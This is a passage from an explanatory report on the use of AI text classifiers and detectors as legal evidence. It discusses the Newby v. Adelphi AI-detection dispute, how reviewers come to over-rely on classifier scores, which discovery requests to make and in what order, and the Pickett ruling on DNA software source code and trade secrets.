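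Turner warns that a prosecutor who relies uncritically on AI to look for exculpatory evidence can violate a defendant's right to due process if the tool misses it. A defence lawyer who defers too much to such a tool may be giving her client constitutionally ineffective assistance. Both lawyers could face professional discipline. Turner wants stricter regulation, and public investment to make reliable and secure tools available to both sides.

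The survey shows how lawyers say they use AI, but it doesn't measure what they miss. Human reviewers can't recover evidence that the tool never selected, such as a message saying "only kidding". The prosecutor would need to run a second search designed to find evidence for the defence, and keep a record of how she ran it.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

A dispute over a university essay shows what can happen when nobody clearly takes responsibility for a classifier's score. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from a university support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero. Turnitin, a program that checks student work, had scored it 100% AI-generated. Oelze also thought it did not sound like Newby, or like any college student.

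Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which both gave a 0% chance that AI had written the essay. On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, sent him a notice stating that Oelze had found him responsible. The next day Oelze wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to "make their own decision", so each man had apparently treated the other as the person who decided.

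Newby appealed, and Lacombe rejected the appeal himself, writing that a group of faculty members had found Oelze's evidence sufficient. The penalty was only a plagiarism workshop, but a second offence could have led to expulsion. The family spent more than $100,000 on legal costs, according to Newsday.

In Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. She gave several reasons:

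- Oelze's email had undermined his own accusation.
- Newby had not had the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, which the university's rules promised.
- Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- The same officer had made the decision and heard the appeal.

These reasons concern fair process. Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin is reliable or whether Newby had used AI. At least one of the three detectors was badly wrong about the essay, but their disagreement doesn't show which. Newby's parents had chosen the two besides Turnitin, and a family could keep trying detectors until one gave the answer it wanted. Still, someone had to consider the conflicting results and explain why they did or didn't matter.

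The University of Minnesota won a similar case, *Yang v. Neprash*, in October 2025, brought by a doctoral student it had expelled for allegedly using AI in an exam. According to the law firm Steptoe, the professor's reasons were that the answers didn't match the student's earlier writing and included ideas the class had not covered. The student received detailed notice of the allegations, had an advocate, and could present evidence and appeal. The court found that this satisfied due process and dismissed his complaint.

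The two cases are only loosely comparable, because the judge in *Newby* asked whether a private university had followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its finding, while the court in *Yang* considered due process at a public university. But Yang could dispute specific reasons, such as whether an idea really was missing from the course, whereas Newby could offer little against a score of 100% except other scores. Steptoe advises universities to treat a detector's flag as a lead to follow up, not as proof. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026) adds that someone not involved in the original decision should hear the appeal.

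### Whether reviewers correct a classifier

Turnitin told Newsday that its software should be "one, but not the only, tool" that educators use. The maker of the facial-recognition software in the Lipps case gave a similar warning. Both companies relied on people to catch their products' mistakes, but the people responsible did not catch the problem in time in either case.

Other reviewers do overrule software. People who checked automated matches of airline passengers usually overruled them. But overruling a tool can make the result worse. In the Redgrave comparison, contract reviewers rejected responsive documents that the older tool had flagged.

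These examples show that reviewers sometimes follow a tool and sometimes don't, but they don't show how often a police officer would follow a wrong threat score. Airline matches, litigation documents and essays are very different from messages about a possible murder, where an officer may be afraid to dismiss a real threat.

The police can check whether their reviewers are relying too heavily on the classifier's score by counting how many flagged messages they mark as threats. The invented classifier flags about 1,090 messages in a collection of a million, and only 90 of those flagged are real threats. If officers marked 700 of the flagged messages as threats, they would be wrong about at least 610, which suggests that they were trusting the score. Marking about 90 would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that they had read carefully, because they might have marked the wrong 90.

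An experiment would show more clearly whether seeing a classifier's score leads officers to mistake harmless messages for threats. Suppose the police randomly divide officers into two groups and give both the same 50 harmless messages, all of which the classifier wrongly scored above 0.80, mixed with real threats. The messages should be old ones, so that nobody acts on a false alarm. Only one group sees the scores. If the officers in that group call 20 of the harmless messages threats on average, and the others call only 5 of them threats, seeing the score caused many of the mistakes. The police could then hide the score until an officer has recorded a first opinion.

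### What to request, and in what order

An opposing party should start with requests that cost little and are hard to refuse:

1. the record of how the other side used the classifier,
2. a random sample of the items it did not flag,
3. access to test the same version, and
4. the weights or source code.

The first letter should also ask the other side to preserve the exact version of the model. The Dutch police, for example, retrain their theme models regularly, according to the Algorithm Register. Knowing which version produced a score is of limited use if that version no longer exists. The developer can also supply a hash of the weights file, a short code calculated from the file's contents, without revealing anything useful to a competitor. If the file used for later tests has the same hash, it is almost certainly the same file.

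The record should contain everything in the table at the start of this section, plus the exact text that entered the model. For a prompted system, it should also include the full instructions, the output format and the result of every run. Counsel can base some challenges on this record alone, without an expert in neural networks. For example, it may show that the program cut off the end of a long email, or that an officer marked 300 messages in ten minutes.

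The party's second request should be for a random sample of unflagged items with their scores, to check what the classifier missed. Its own people should label the items before they see the scores. If the threshold was 0.80, the party should also ask for the items that scored between 0.60 and 0.80, because a slightly lower threshold would have flagged some of them. In a criminal case, many of these messages will belong to people unconnected to the case, so a judge may let only the lawyers read them.

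Testing access comes next and lets the party run edited texts, such as "he sleeps tonight, fever's gone", through the classifier. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and return only the scores. The parties should agree on the number of runs and, before testing, confirm that the system still gives the original message a score of 0.90. If it doesn't, the other side has to explain what has changed.

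The request for the weights comes last because they are the hardest to obtain, and an expert needs them only for some explanation methods and for tests that change the model's internals. The earlier steps can help justify the request. For example, a lawyer who can show that the score changed from 0.90 to 0.40 in an unexplained rerun has a much better argument than one who says only that the model is a black box.

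### The trade-secret reply

Developers of commercial classifiers often claim that their weights, code or training data are trade secrets. American courts have already considered this argument in cases involving DNA analysis software. In 2017 police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting. Some of the DNA on a gun and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source.

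New Jersey courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on its reliability. The defence asked for the source code. Mark Perlin, the prosecution's expert and a co-founder of the company that developed TrueAllele, replied that the code was a trade secret and unnecessary for the case. He pointed to more than 30 validation studies and publications. He also estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the 170,000 lines.

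The company offered an inspection, but on restrictive terms. The defence expert would have to work under supervision and on video, take notes only by hand, and accept an automatic $1,000,000 fine for any breach. He objected that he could not run the code or properly document his findings. The judge sided with the prosecution.

In February 2021 an appeal court reversed that decision. Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) holds that the answer to a trade-secret claim is a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The defence was entitled to the source code and to documents about design, testing, bug reports and changes. A defendant first has to show a particular need for them, and the judge should consider:

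- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert,
- how specific the request is,
- how the court can protect the company's property, and
- anything else that matters in the case.

The court relied partly on what earlier inspections had found. After a federal judge unsealed the code of FST, a DNA program used in thousands of New York prosecutions, reviewers found that it did not work as intended. Upturn, a group that supported Pickett's request, told the court that the FST code did not implement the methods in the program's validation studies. The court also cited coding errors in STRmix, another DNA program. STRmix (2021) replied that the supporting briefs made some incorrect statements about its software.

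Upturn also pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited. A record of version numbers and test dates is enough to discover such a problem without the source code, which is another reason to request the record first.

The ruling is a limited precedent for text classifiers because it comes from one state and covers new DNA software at a hearing on reliability. Courts in other states had protected TrueAllele's code as a trade secret, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. An order that granted only "the source code" could also give the defence very little information about a neural classifier, because the code that runs a BERT-type model is mostly public and fairly short, and the model's behaviour depends on its weights.

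The request should therefore name the weights, a description of the training data, and the code that prepares texts for the model. An expert might find an ordinary programming mistake in that code, such as a step that deletes part of a message. The protective order should allow the expert to run the model, save the results and discuss them with other defence experts.

If the developer still refuses, the prosecutor can proceed without the score. She can offer "he sleeps tonight" as a message that police found on a phone, disclose how they found it, and use the rest of the conversation to try to prove what it meant.
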